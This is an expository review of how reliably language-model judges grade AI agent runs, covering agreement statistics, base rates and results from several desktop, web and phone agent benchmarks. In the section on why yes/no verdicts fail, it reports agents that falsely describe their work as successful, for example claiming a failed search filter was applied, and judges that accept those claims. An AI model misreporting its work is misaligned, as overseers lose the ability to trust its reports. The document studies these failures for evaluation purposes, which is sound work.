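# How reliably language models judge partial progress and final outcomes in agent evaluation

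## What is graded in an agent's run, and how a judge's reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a computer desktop. It works through a task by acting, reading the result and choosing the next action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. A short program can score some tasks, but many others have no such program, because the product is a report or a conversation, or because the evaluator wants to know something about the attempt that the final files do not show. In those cases, evaluators usually have a second language model read a record of the attempt and grade it. How reliable the grade is depends a good deal on what that model is asked to judge.

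### One small task and four questions

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, gives its human annotators an example task in which the agent must open a file named Presentation.PPT, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the result as Presentation V2.PPT. At each step the agent receives a screenshot, writes its reasoning, and clicks or types. The trajectory is the full record of these steps, including the final answer. A judge is a language model that grades the trajectory or its result. A verifier is a program that checks the end state, in this case a script that looks for the new file and reads the title of its last slide.

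In an outcome judgment, a grader decides whether the task is done, yes or no. A grader can also judge whether the run reached a particular intermediate state, called a milestone. Wang and colleagues divide the task into four milestones, each with its own yes-or-no grade: the file is open, the new slide exists, the slide has its title, and the file has its new name.

A progress judgment is a verdict on whether a single step advanced the work, which can happen without completing a milestone. If clicking the "New Slide" button adds a slide, the step has completed a milestone. If the click only opens a menu of layouts, there is no slide yet, but most people would say that the work has advanced. Under the annotation guide, a step must make an observable, meaningful advance, and checking work generally gets no credit. The annotator must still decide what is meaningful.

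A grader can also give the whole run a single holistic score, say from 0 to 10. Suppose the agent adds and titles the slide correctly but then saves over the original file. The run fails on outcome. It reached three of four milestones, so its partial credit, measured as the share of milestones reached, is 0.75. The holistic score might be 7 for the work done, or 3 because the user has lost the original presentation, and the state of the computer doesn't determine which is right.

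"A slide with this title exists" describes a file, but to judge whether "the run is getting closer", the grader has to imagine a route to the goal and compare the current state with it. Much of the evidence on judges depends on this difference.

The evidence a judge can read also matters. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary judge as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the verdict $\hat{y}$ depends only on the thing under evaluation, $x$, and the supplied context, $C$, such as a rubric or a reference answer. If the screenshots never show the saved presentation, such a judge can only infer that it exists, whereas a judge with its own tools could open the folder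 and check.

### Why evaluators want intermediate scores, and distrust them

Agents often fail long tasks before producing anything to inspect. An agent that fails at the first milestone and one that fails at the ninth both leave no finished product, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a check of the final files gives both a zero. The longer the run, the more information a single pass/fail grade loses. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, runs by 17 models averaged 239 episodes of interaction and 89 minutes, and many made real progress without finishing. Pass/fail grades also do little to distinguish agents on a very hard benchmark. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), which tests research agents, rejected pass/fail grading of whole tasks because most or all agents would have failed every task.

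Anthropic argues for partial credit from the user's perspective. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and the score should reflect that. Intermediate results can also show when a failure occurred. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), repeated checkpoints show whether progress continues, stalls or disappears.

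The distrust has several sources. *DeepWeb-Bench* rejected both pass/fail grading and a single task-level score from a strong judge, the latter because earlier studies had found that such scores vary noticeably between judge models. Individual steps can be ambiguous even to a careful reader. If an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could reasonably count the step as progress or not. Agents can also reach most goals in more than one way. An agent that saves a copy under the new name and then edits the copy ends with the right presentation, but a grader who expected the save to come last may mark it down. For this reason, Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

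Judges also give credit for work that never happened. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second judge to audit positive scores flagged by fixed warning rules, and found 143 that the execution record did not support. The most frequent pattern was a run stuck in a deadlock loop, and in many cases the primary judge had mistaken plausible text for completed execution. The figure is a count, not an error rate, and a model made the final decisions instead of a person. This kind of error is especially worrying in intermediate scores, because an unfinished run may consist largely of statements about what the agent is going to do.

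### Reliability and validity

A judge's verdict is reliable if the same judge repeats it on a second run or another rater agrees with it, and valid if it is correct. A judge that always answers "no" is perfectly reliable across repeated runs, even though it is wrong whenever the correct answer is "yes".

A judge's consistency across repeated runs is relatively easy to measure. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which grades how agents act in risky situations, ran each of three judges three times on 243 samples, with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at zero. The three runs gave the same verdict on 86.6% to 98.8% of samples, depending on the judge and the question. Average scores can stay stable even when individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged judge on 500 pairs of chat answers. The total score moved by about one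 point, but the win, tie or loss changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues report that their judge's mean score against human labels differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs. This is reassuring about the mean but doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

A judge's verdicts can be very stable and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers, showing them each pair in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of a maximum of 1, but it favoured one position by 19 percentage points over an even split, regardless of what the answers said.

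Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rating the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than three people did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. That seems right, but the people barely agreed among themselves, which makes their average a poor standard and must account for some of the weak correlation.

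Writers do not agree on what "reliability" means. The title of *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses it to mean agreement with human ratings, which other writers call validity.

Measuring a judge's validity requires a correct answer to compare against, and the four questions about the presentation differ in how that answer can be obtained. A program can check whether Presentation V2.PPT exists, but not whether opening a menu advanced the work. For questions like the second, researchers use human labels, and "valid" comes to mean "agrees with people". *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns against confusing agreement with accuracy, because agreement statistics measure whether two raters give the same labels, while someone choosing a judge wants to know how often its labels are correct. This distinction is hard to apply to progress judgments, where the human label is usually the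 only standard available.

### The measures

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, provides counts that can illustrate the definitions. Annotators graded a sample of yes/no criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, which produced usable human labels for 278 decisions.

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: fail | 16 | 64 |

Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are correct, here 186 of 198, or 94%. Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the judge marks "yes", here 186 of 202, or 92%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true "no" cases that the judge marks "yes", here 12 of 76, or 16%. A high false-alarm rate inflates an agent's score because the judge credits work the agent did not do.

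F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The *ShellBench* counts give F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.82, for a macro-F1 of 0.88.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

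Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no". For *ShellBench*, $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ is about 0.60, which yields the published kappa of 0.75. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) follows a common convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Its human annotators, who compared answers with a reference, had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other.

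Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and uses the same scale, but it takes any number of raters and also handles ordered or numerical grades. The raters can be repeated runs of one judge. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used it this way on agent trajectories and found that judges were most consistent across runs when grading concrete behaviour, with alphas of 0.934 for execution efficiency and 0.907 for tool selection. Alphas were lower for the quality of the plan and the logical consistency of the run.

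AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a judge that returns a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change if a judge scores every run two points too high. Correlation also ignores a constant error like this. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that consistently scores too low and reaches a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. Such errors matter for a holistic score, where an evaluator may want to take a 7 at face value.

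### What the base rate does to an agreement figure

In the human labels of *OSWorld-Pro*, 10.6% of steps complete a milestone. A judge that answered "no" for every step would therefore be 89.4% accurate without identifying a single completed milestone. Its F1 would be 0.94 for "no" (precision 0.894, recall 1) and 0 for "yes", giving a macro-F1 of about 0.47. Its kappa would be exactly 0, because the agreement expected by chance with a judge that never varies its answer is also 89.4%.

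The judge in *ShellBench* agreed with people 89.9% of the time. This raw agreement rate differs by half a percentage point from that of a program that always answers "no".

Even within one set of trajectories, a judge can agree with people equally often on two questions but be less reliable on one of them. In this set, 10.6% of the steps complete a milestone and 59.8% make progress towards one. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of steps for both questions and gives "yes" as often as they do, its kappa is 0.79 for progress but 0.47 for completion.

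Kappa does not fully solve this problem, because it also depends on the base rate. When nearly every label is the same, a few disagreements can make it very low. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 between two annotators whose ratings matched 78.6% of the time, almost all of them 4s and 5s. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found kappas around zero for judges looking for rare violations in coding agents' runs, and attributes them largely to this effect. That explanation is mathematically sound, but it does not show that the judges are reliable. With so few violations in the data, high raw agreement is almost no evidence that a judge would catch one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason.

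Studies also differ in what they count. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chat answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for all 21 judges they tested. They attributed the gap to chance, but their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, correcting the best judge's raw agreement of 0.849 gives about 0.77, well above its reported kappa of 0.511, so much of the gap probably comes from the ties.

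The number of grades on the scale also affects measured reliability. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), macro-F1 between judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with a third, "partial" grade. If each grade were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three, so some of that drop would occur even if the judges were no worse.

Raw agreement figures from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly, and kappa and macro-F1 scores are only slightly more comparable. Norman and colleagues report that the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a kappa of 0.489 on MT-Bench and 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. It is safer to compare one judge's results on two questions about the same trajectories, taking each question's base rate into account.

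## Do judges agree with people that a task is finished?

Deciding whether a whole task is done is simpler than judging partial progress, so judges' performance on it is a useful baseline. In three studies with human labels, covering websites, phone apps and tool use, the better judges agreed with people on roughly 85 to 90% of runs, about as often as two people agree with each other. But judges with nearly the same overall agreement can make opposite errors, with some passing work that failed and others failing work that succeeded.

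### Three questions about the same web runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,302 agent runs from five web benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in office software. Six experts divided the labelling. They read each run's screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website itself when the screenshots were not enough. For every run they answered three yes/no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress towards the goal. A second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time.

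Twelve judges assessed whether the agent had succeeded in each of 1,106 test runs. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It read the agent's actions and reasoning, along with the accessibility tree of the final page, a text outline of the elements on it. Because no judge exceeded 70% precision, Lù and colleagues conclude that judges are not yet a reliable way to assess agents.

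That conclusion is a little harsh, because precision depends on the share of runs that succeed. The experts passed only 295 of the 1,106 runs, or 27%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o correctly passed about 245 runs, wrongly passed 106 and wrongly failed 50. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 13%, and it agreed with the experts on 86% of runs, for a kappa of about 0.66. With the same error rates on a set where half the runs succeed, its precision would be 86%. But precision is the right measure for training a new agent on runs the judge has passed, since three in ten of those examples would be failures.

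A judge can also have the same precision on two benchmarks but make errors at very different rates. GPT-4o's precision was 63.0% on both VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, and WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks. On VisualWebArena, it passed about 20% of the failed runs and 86% of the successful ones. On WorkArena++, where successes were rarer, it passed only 6% of the failed runs and 56% of the successful ones.

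One of the twelve judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or above counted as a success. Its precision was 52.5%, the lowest of the twelve. This is weak evidence against ratings, because this judge used Llama 3.3 and most of the others used a different model. Llama 3.3 reached 67.7% precision when it answered yes or no, but in that case it was given the agent's actions and the final page, while the rating judge was given summaries of how the pages had changed. A stricter cutoff might also have raised the rating judge's precision.

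The other two labels, side effects and repetition, show how much a judge's reliability depends on the question. On side effects, GPT-4o mini had a precision of about 7% with every input. The recall figures imply that the experts marked side effects in 72 runs, or 6.5% of the test set, so flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise. On repetition, its precision was 78 to 93%, but its recall ranged from 17% to 59% depending on the input. Recall was lowest when the judge received a screenshot of the final page, which doesn't show what the agent did earlier.

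Larger models were much better at finding loops. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree found 96.9% of them with a precision of 80.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well. Just over half the runs contained a loop, so GPT-4o's kappa for loops works out to about 0.71, slightly higher than its kappa for success. No model did well on side effects, where the highest precision was 14.1%.

The repetition question is partly about progress, since a loop counts only if it fails to move the task forward. A judge can apparently recognise a lack of progress as reliably as success when it shows up as a few repeated actions in the record. To recognise a side effect, the judge has to work out which actions were unnecessary and what they might have changed, which the record may not show. Judgments about how an agent worked are often harder. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026),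 judges agreed with people less about the agent's process than about the outcome in all three settings tested.

### Newer judges and the quality of the labels

The models in the 2025 study are all dated now. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had newer models pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs in JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 70.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning was right 94.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Recent judges can therefore be very good at checking a single answer, but their accuracy varies widely, and checking a long agent run is a different task.

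Some of AgentRewardBench's human labels may also be wrong, which would limit even a perfect judge's score. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert reread 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. If the same share of all the labelled successes were wrong, a perfect judge's recall on these labels would be only about 73%. One expert's review of 30 runs is not enough to establish that rate, but the example does look like an annotator's mistake, and mistakes of this kind lower strict judges' scores the most.

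### Phone apps and tool use

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built MobileJudgeBench, a similar test of LLM judges for agents that operate Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs from 68 apps, with two to four students per run, and settled disagreements by discussion. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of their verdicts. The labels record only whether a whole run succeeded, while those in *OSWorld-Pro* also cover single steps.

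This study tested 30 judges, pairing each of five models with six ways of presenting a run, and their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A judge that passed every run would have scored 52.8%, the share of runs that succeeded, so even the worst judge was well above that baseline. The best was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest presentation, a list of the agent's actions with up to 48 screenshots. The worst was GPT-5-mini with only the last screenshot and an outline of the elements on that screen, and it rejected 38% of the successful runs.

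Another method had the model break the task into necessary sub-goals and check each one. For all five models, this was less accurate than the simple presentation, scoring 78.1 to 83.7% against 84.9 to 90.9%. This isn't a fair test of milestones, since the model wrote the sub-goals itself and nobody reviewed them.

To find out why judges fail, Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five methods adapted from earlier benchmarks had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that it rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and 71 were failures that it accepted. The researchers describe GPT-5-mini as conservative and Qwen2.5-VL as permissive. However, how a run is presented to the judge also matters, because GPT-5-mini found 95.1% of the successes with the simple method, which this analysis left out.

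A third study, *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that call tools in simulated phone apps, using information from pictures that a user sends. Three experts labeled 100 runs using the same material as the judges, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.78). Four judges agreed with the experts' majority on 80 to 87% of the runs (kappa 0.58 to 0.74).

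Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 86 of the 100 runs. It passed 2 of the 56 failures and rejected 12 of the 44 successes. Qwen 3.5 was right on 87, but it passed 10 of the failures and rejected 3 of the successes. Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet because they would rather underestimate an agent's success rate than overestimate it.

They also point out that Sonnet's kappa of 0.71 is close to the experts' 0.78. This comparison favors the judge, because it measures Sonnet against a majority vote and the experts against one another. If pairs of experts agreed 89.3% of the time, the three must have split on about 16 of the 100 runs, so an average expert disagreed with the majority on about 5, while Sonnet disagreed with it on 14. The experts have an advantage because their own votes help form the majority, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

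The table compares selected graders from the three studies. The rates for the web runs are calculated from the published precision, recall and success counts.

| Study | Grader | Successes among the runs | Agreement with people | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27% | 86% | 13% | 17% |
| Lù and colleagues | Rule-based verifiers | 27% | 85% | 4% | 44% |
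| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, up to 48 screenshots | 53% | 91% | 15% | 4% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, last screenshot | 53% | 76% | 7% | 38% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 86% | 4% | 27% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 87% | 18% | 7% |

The best phone judge had a precision of 87.6%, 18 points higher than GPT-4o's on the web, but it passed a slightly larger share of the failed runs. Its precision was higher because the phone set had more successes and the judge found nearly all of them, so the increase is weak evidence of whether judges have become better at spotting failure.

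A judge can give a fair number of wrong verdicts and still rank agents much as people do. Wang, Gu and colleagues calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, and the rates from the most accurate judge had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those from people. A lenient Qwen2.5-VL judge reached 0.92, although its success rates were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

An agent's measured success rate depends more on the choice of judge than its rank does. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had a success rate of 48.8% with Sonnet as judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5, but the order of the agents hardly changed. However, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents 1.3 points higher.

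### Why yes/no verdicts still fail

Sometimes the record doesn't show the end state. One phone agent added several songs to the playing queue through a menu, as asked, but never opened the queue. No screenshot showed the result, so the judges rejected a successful run. Another agent created the right folder and then moved to a different screen, and the judges went by the last image. Wang, Gu and colleagues call this error last-frame anchoring. It was the most common kind among the 48 GPT-5-mini failures, accounting for 12 of them.

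Missing evidence can also hide a failure. In a note-taking task, the editor displayed the right file name and text, but the agent had not saved the note, so the file didn't exist. Unlike in the folder example, more screenshots wouldn't help here. A judge would have to check the device itself, as the verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) does after each run.

Judges can also accept an agent's false claims about its own work. One web agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row but described it in its reasoning as the correct one. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another case, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this.

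An experiment by Lù and colleagues suggests that the judge relied heavily on the agent's account. When GPT-4o mini saw only the agent's actions, page addresses and reasoning, without the final screenshot or accessibility tree, its precision was 60.7%. This was barely lower than the 61.5 to 64.5% it reached with some view of the final page.

*MM-ToolSandBox* instructs its judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's statements. This evidently does not make every model strict, since Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5 still passed 16% and 18% of failed runs, while Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed very few.

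Many verdicts are wrong simply because the judge overlooks part of the task. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, and the agent put it in the cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. For a task to find the nearest parking lot, the judges accepted a run in which the agent had opened one of the search results, but they didn't check the distance. Ignored constraints and half-finished tasks account for 54 of the 78 failures with Qwen2.5-VL. A separate yes/no check for each requirement might keep the judge from treating progress as completion.

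In other cases the goal is unclear. One phone task reads "Start chatting in message." The benchmark counts it as done once the agent reaches the screen for a new conversation, but judges required a sent message, as many people might. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) addresses this by giving the judge a hint for each task, for example that success means the user's comment appears on the post's page. The judge also answers questions about side effects, loops and efficiency before the question about success, an order intended to reduce confirmation bias.

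Wang, Gu and colleagues blame ambiguity for 22 runs that both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL misjudged. For some of these, a weakness the two models share seems at least as likely a cause. Both models accepted 17 of the 22 as successes when they were failures, and the study also finds that both are easily misled by a screen that only looks right.

Even when the goal is clear, the verdict depends on how strict the criteria are. To pass the judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a run must complete the main action, get the details right, use the tools validly, cause no side effects and give accurate information. A separate program gives partial credit by comparing the agent's changes to the app data with the expected changes. Among runs with a partial credit of at least 0.8, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's, mostly over wrong details, inaccurate information or side effects. Sonnet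 was the judge, so some of the rejected runs were probably successes, but a task can still be unfinished when the final state is nearly right.

### Verifiers that reject valid solutions

The rule-based verifiers that come with web benchmarks also make mistakes. One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the verifier rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Over the whole test set, Lù and colleagues measured the precision of such verifiers at 83.8% and their recall at only 55.9%. The verifiers passed about 32 failures and rejected about 130 successes, for a total of about 162 errors, compared with 156 for the GPT-4o judge.

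The two kinds of grader therefore distort success rates in opposite directions, as the WebArena results show.

| Agent | People | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the verifier also both wrongly ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, which people rated 9 points higher. Favouritism towards its own model doesn't explain the judge's error, because the judge also uses GPT-4o.

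These errors also affect research on judges. According to Lù and colleagues, an earlier study measured judges against WebArena's verifier, and the best judge agreed with it 80.6% of the time. But the verifier missed 46% of the WebArena runs that experts considered successful, so some of the judge's apparent errors in that study may have been correct verdicts.

Other verifiers do much better. On WorkArena's basic office tasks, the verifier passed 92% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones. AndroidWorld, one of the phone benchmarks, uses scripts that inspect the state of the device. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that these scripts agreed with people on 94.6% of the AndroidWorld runs in the data, compared with 92.2% for the best judge tested on them. The Acadia example and the AndroidWorld result suggest that a program is most trustworthy when it checks a state the agent had to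 produce, and least trustworthy when it compares the wording of an answer.

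## Do judges agree with people about progress within a task?

The evidence on progress judgments comes from agent runs that people labelled step by step. In the most direct test so far, a good judge recognised a completed milestone almost as reliably as a person did, but was much less reliable at judging whether a step had made progress.

### Four labels for every step

Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, collected 67,264 human labels on agents' runs through 305 desktop tasks. The runs averaged 55 steps. A language model first divided each task into subgoals. The researchers instructed it to give each subgoal a single objective, worded so that an agent could not partially fulfil it. People then corrected the lists, producing 2,814 subgoals, or 9.2 per task.

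The annotators also removed tasks that would have been hard to grade. They kept a task only if its goal scored 5 out of 5 for clarity and safety, and only if each subgoal depended on the one before it.

For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working toward, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. A subgoal is feasible if the agent could still complete it in this environment. If the annotator judged a subgoal infeasible, the step could not count as progress or completion. A step that completes a subgoal always counts as progress.

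The annotation guide settles many doubtful cases. A click that does nothing gets a "no" for progress even if it was sensible to try, and a check of finished work gets a "yes" only in cases such as when it reveals a problem that changes what the agent does next. Only one step can complete a subgoal, and if the agent starts over, only the final attempt counts.

In one task, the agent has to produce a set of business documents. The first of 13 subgoals is to create a workbook in a folder named "server". Early in the run, the agent double-clicked the folder. The annotator marked this step as progress but not completion, because the workbook did not exist yet. Opening the folder is a natural way to begin, although an agent could save a workbook there without opening it.

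Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. An experienced reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work, and the two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. These figures may be somewhat inflated because annotators revised their labels after the reviewer commented on them, and Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether they compared the reviewer's labels with the original or the revised ones.

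### A whole run in one request

Wang and colleagues first asked the judge about each subgoal at each step in a separate request. With hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, one run could require thousands of requests. The judge was given only one screenshot and wasn't told which subgoals the agent had already worked on. In the folder example, the screenshot was taken before the double-click, so the judge would have had to guess whether the folder opened.

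The next version used one request per step and listed the subgoals the judge had assigned to earlier steps. This cut the number of requests, but they had to run in order, which was slow, and the judge mostly reused information from its earlier answers.

The final version sends all the screenshots, actions and reasoning in a single request, and the judge returns the labels for every step together. This request can reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled it, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the length of the text. The results therefore cover only the GPT-5.6 family, which consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest.

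### Good on completion, poor on progress

The table gives the macro-F1 for each step label, in percent, for people and for selected judges. The last column gives the share of subgoals whose final status (completed or not) matched the human labels.

| Grader | Targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Final status of subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
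| Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8 |
| Terra, maximum reasoning | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Luna, no reasoning | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 84.3 |

With maximum reasoning, Sol came within 3.3 points of people on completion but was 19.4 points behind on progress. Luna did nearly as well as Sol on completion but far worse on progress. A judge that guessed at random, saying "yes" as often as people do, would have a macro-F1 of about 50, so Luna's progress labels were hardly better than guesses.

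The judges were also poor at judging feasibility. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible, while Sol with maximum reasoning marked 5.1%. Together with its macro-F1, these rates imply that Sol recognised only about a fifth of the infeasible steps. To label feasibility, the annotator has to predict what would happen if the agent kept trying. Wang and colleagues give the example of a feasible subgoal that looks impossible because the menu option is hidden in a submenu the agent has not opened.

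More reasoning helped mostly with completion. Between no reasoning and maximum reasoning, Sol gained 26.5 points on completion but only 5.2 on progress, and it lost 5.6 on feasibility. Luna gained 12.1 points on completion and nothing on progress. This may be because extra reasoning lets a judge compare more screenshots with the wording of a subgoal, which doesn't help much when the wording leaves the answer open. Without reasoning, Sol was slightly better on progress than on completion, but its completion score of 67.8 looks like an outlier, because both smaller models scored above 80.

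### Is the gap real?

The scoring method could make the judges look better on completion than they are. Wang and colleagues score each label only if the judge got the previous one right. If the agent clicks "Save", the save fails, and the judge marks the step as both progress and completion, the wrong progress label removes the step from the completion score. The false completion then doesn't count against the judge. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about three in ten of Sol's steps are excluded this way. Luna probably has more steps excluded, since it makes more mistakes about progress.

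The final status of each subgoal is a better test, because it takes every step of the run into account. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for people. A judge that always answered "completed" would be right 65.3% of the time, because agents completed that share of the subgoals. If Sol answers "completed" about as often as people do, its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.87, against 0.90 for people. About 23% of the subgoals were easy to judge because the agent never attempted them. If all the errors fell on the rest, Sol would be wrong on 7.7% of them and people on 5.7%. Sol is therefore still close to people at judging completion after allowing for chance and for the easy subgoals. Luna does less well, as it misjudged about twice as many subgoals as people did.

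The low score for progress is harder to interpret. Sol's macro-F1 was almost 20 points lower for progress than for completion, while people's was only 3.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective than completion, and note that people also agreed less about these labels. But if progress were simply a matter of opinion, two people working independently would not have agreed so well.

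A more likely explanation is that the annotators had rules that the judge was not given. The published prompt includes the instruction to "indicate whether the subgoal is feasible, being progressed towards, and completed", but doesn't define any of these terms. A judge could reasonably count a careful check of finished work as progress and be wrong under a rule that wasn't in its prompt. The prompt's sample answer also labels all three of its steps as feasible and as progress, which may bias the judge towards answering "yes".

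The prompt doesn't define progress or completion. A subgoal such as "Add an agenda slide" makes it mostly clear what counts as completion, but not what counts as progress. Retesting the judge with the full annotation guide would show how much of the gap comes from the missing rules.

Completion here also mostly refers to intermediate states, such as a table of contents in an unfinished report, so the comparison is not between the middle of a task and its end. Sol was reliable about these states well before the whole task was done. But the states were unusually clear, because the researchers wrote each subgoal to be either complete or incomplete and excluded vague tasks.

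### What each label is used for

The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. Wang and colleagues use Sol's completion labels for this score but take feasibility from the human annotators, so the judge's least reliable label doesn't affect it. One wrong completion label can still change the result for a whole task.

Sol also judges runs by GPT-5.6 agents, including its own. The researchers are less worried about favouritism because Sol placed itself below four Claude models on the main score. But the three GPT-5.6 agents come first by share of feasible subgoals completed, with 92.8 to 93.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 follows with 91.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which leads on the main score, has 86.7%. The GPT-5.6 agents may really complete more subgoals while leaving slightly more tasks unfinished, but Sol's rank on the main score is not good evidence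 that it is impartial.

Wang and colleagues also use the weaker progress label to calculate how often different kinds of action make progress. Clicks by Minimax M3 made progress 39.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. This difference is probably real, because it is large and the researchers found screenshots in which Minimax M3 missed the button it was trying to press. The smaller difference between Opus 4.7, at 86.3%, and Opus 4.8 is much less certain, because the judge may credit a model with more progress if it describes its actions more confidently.

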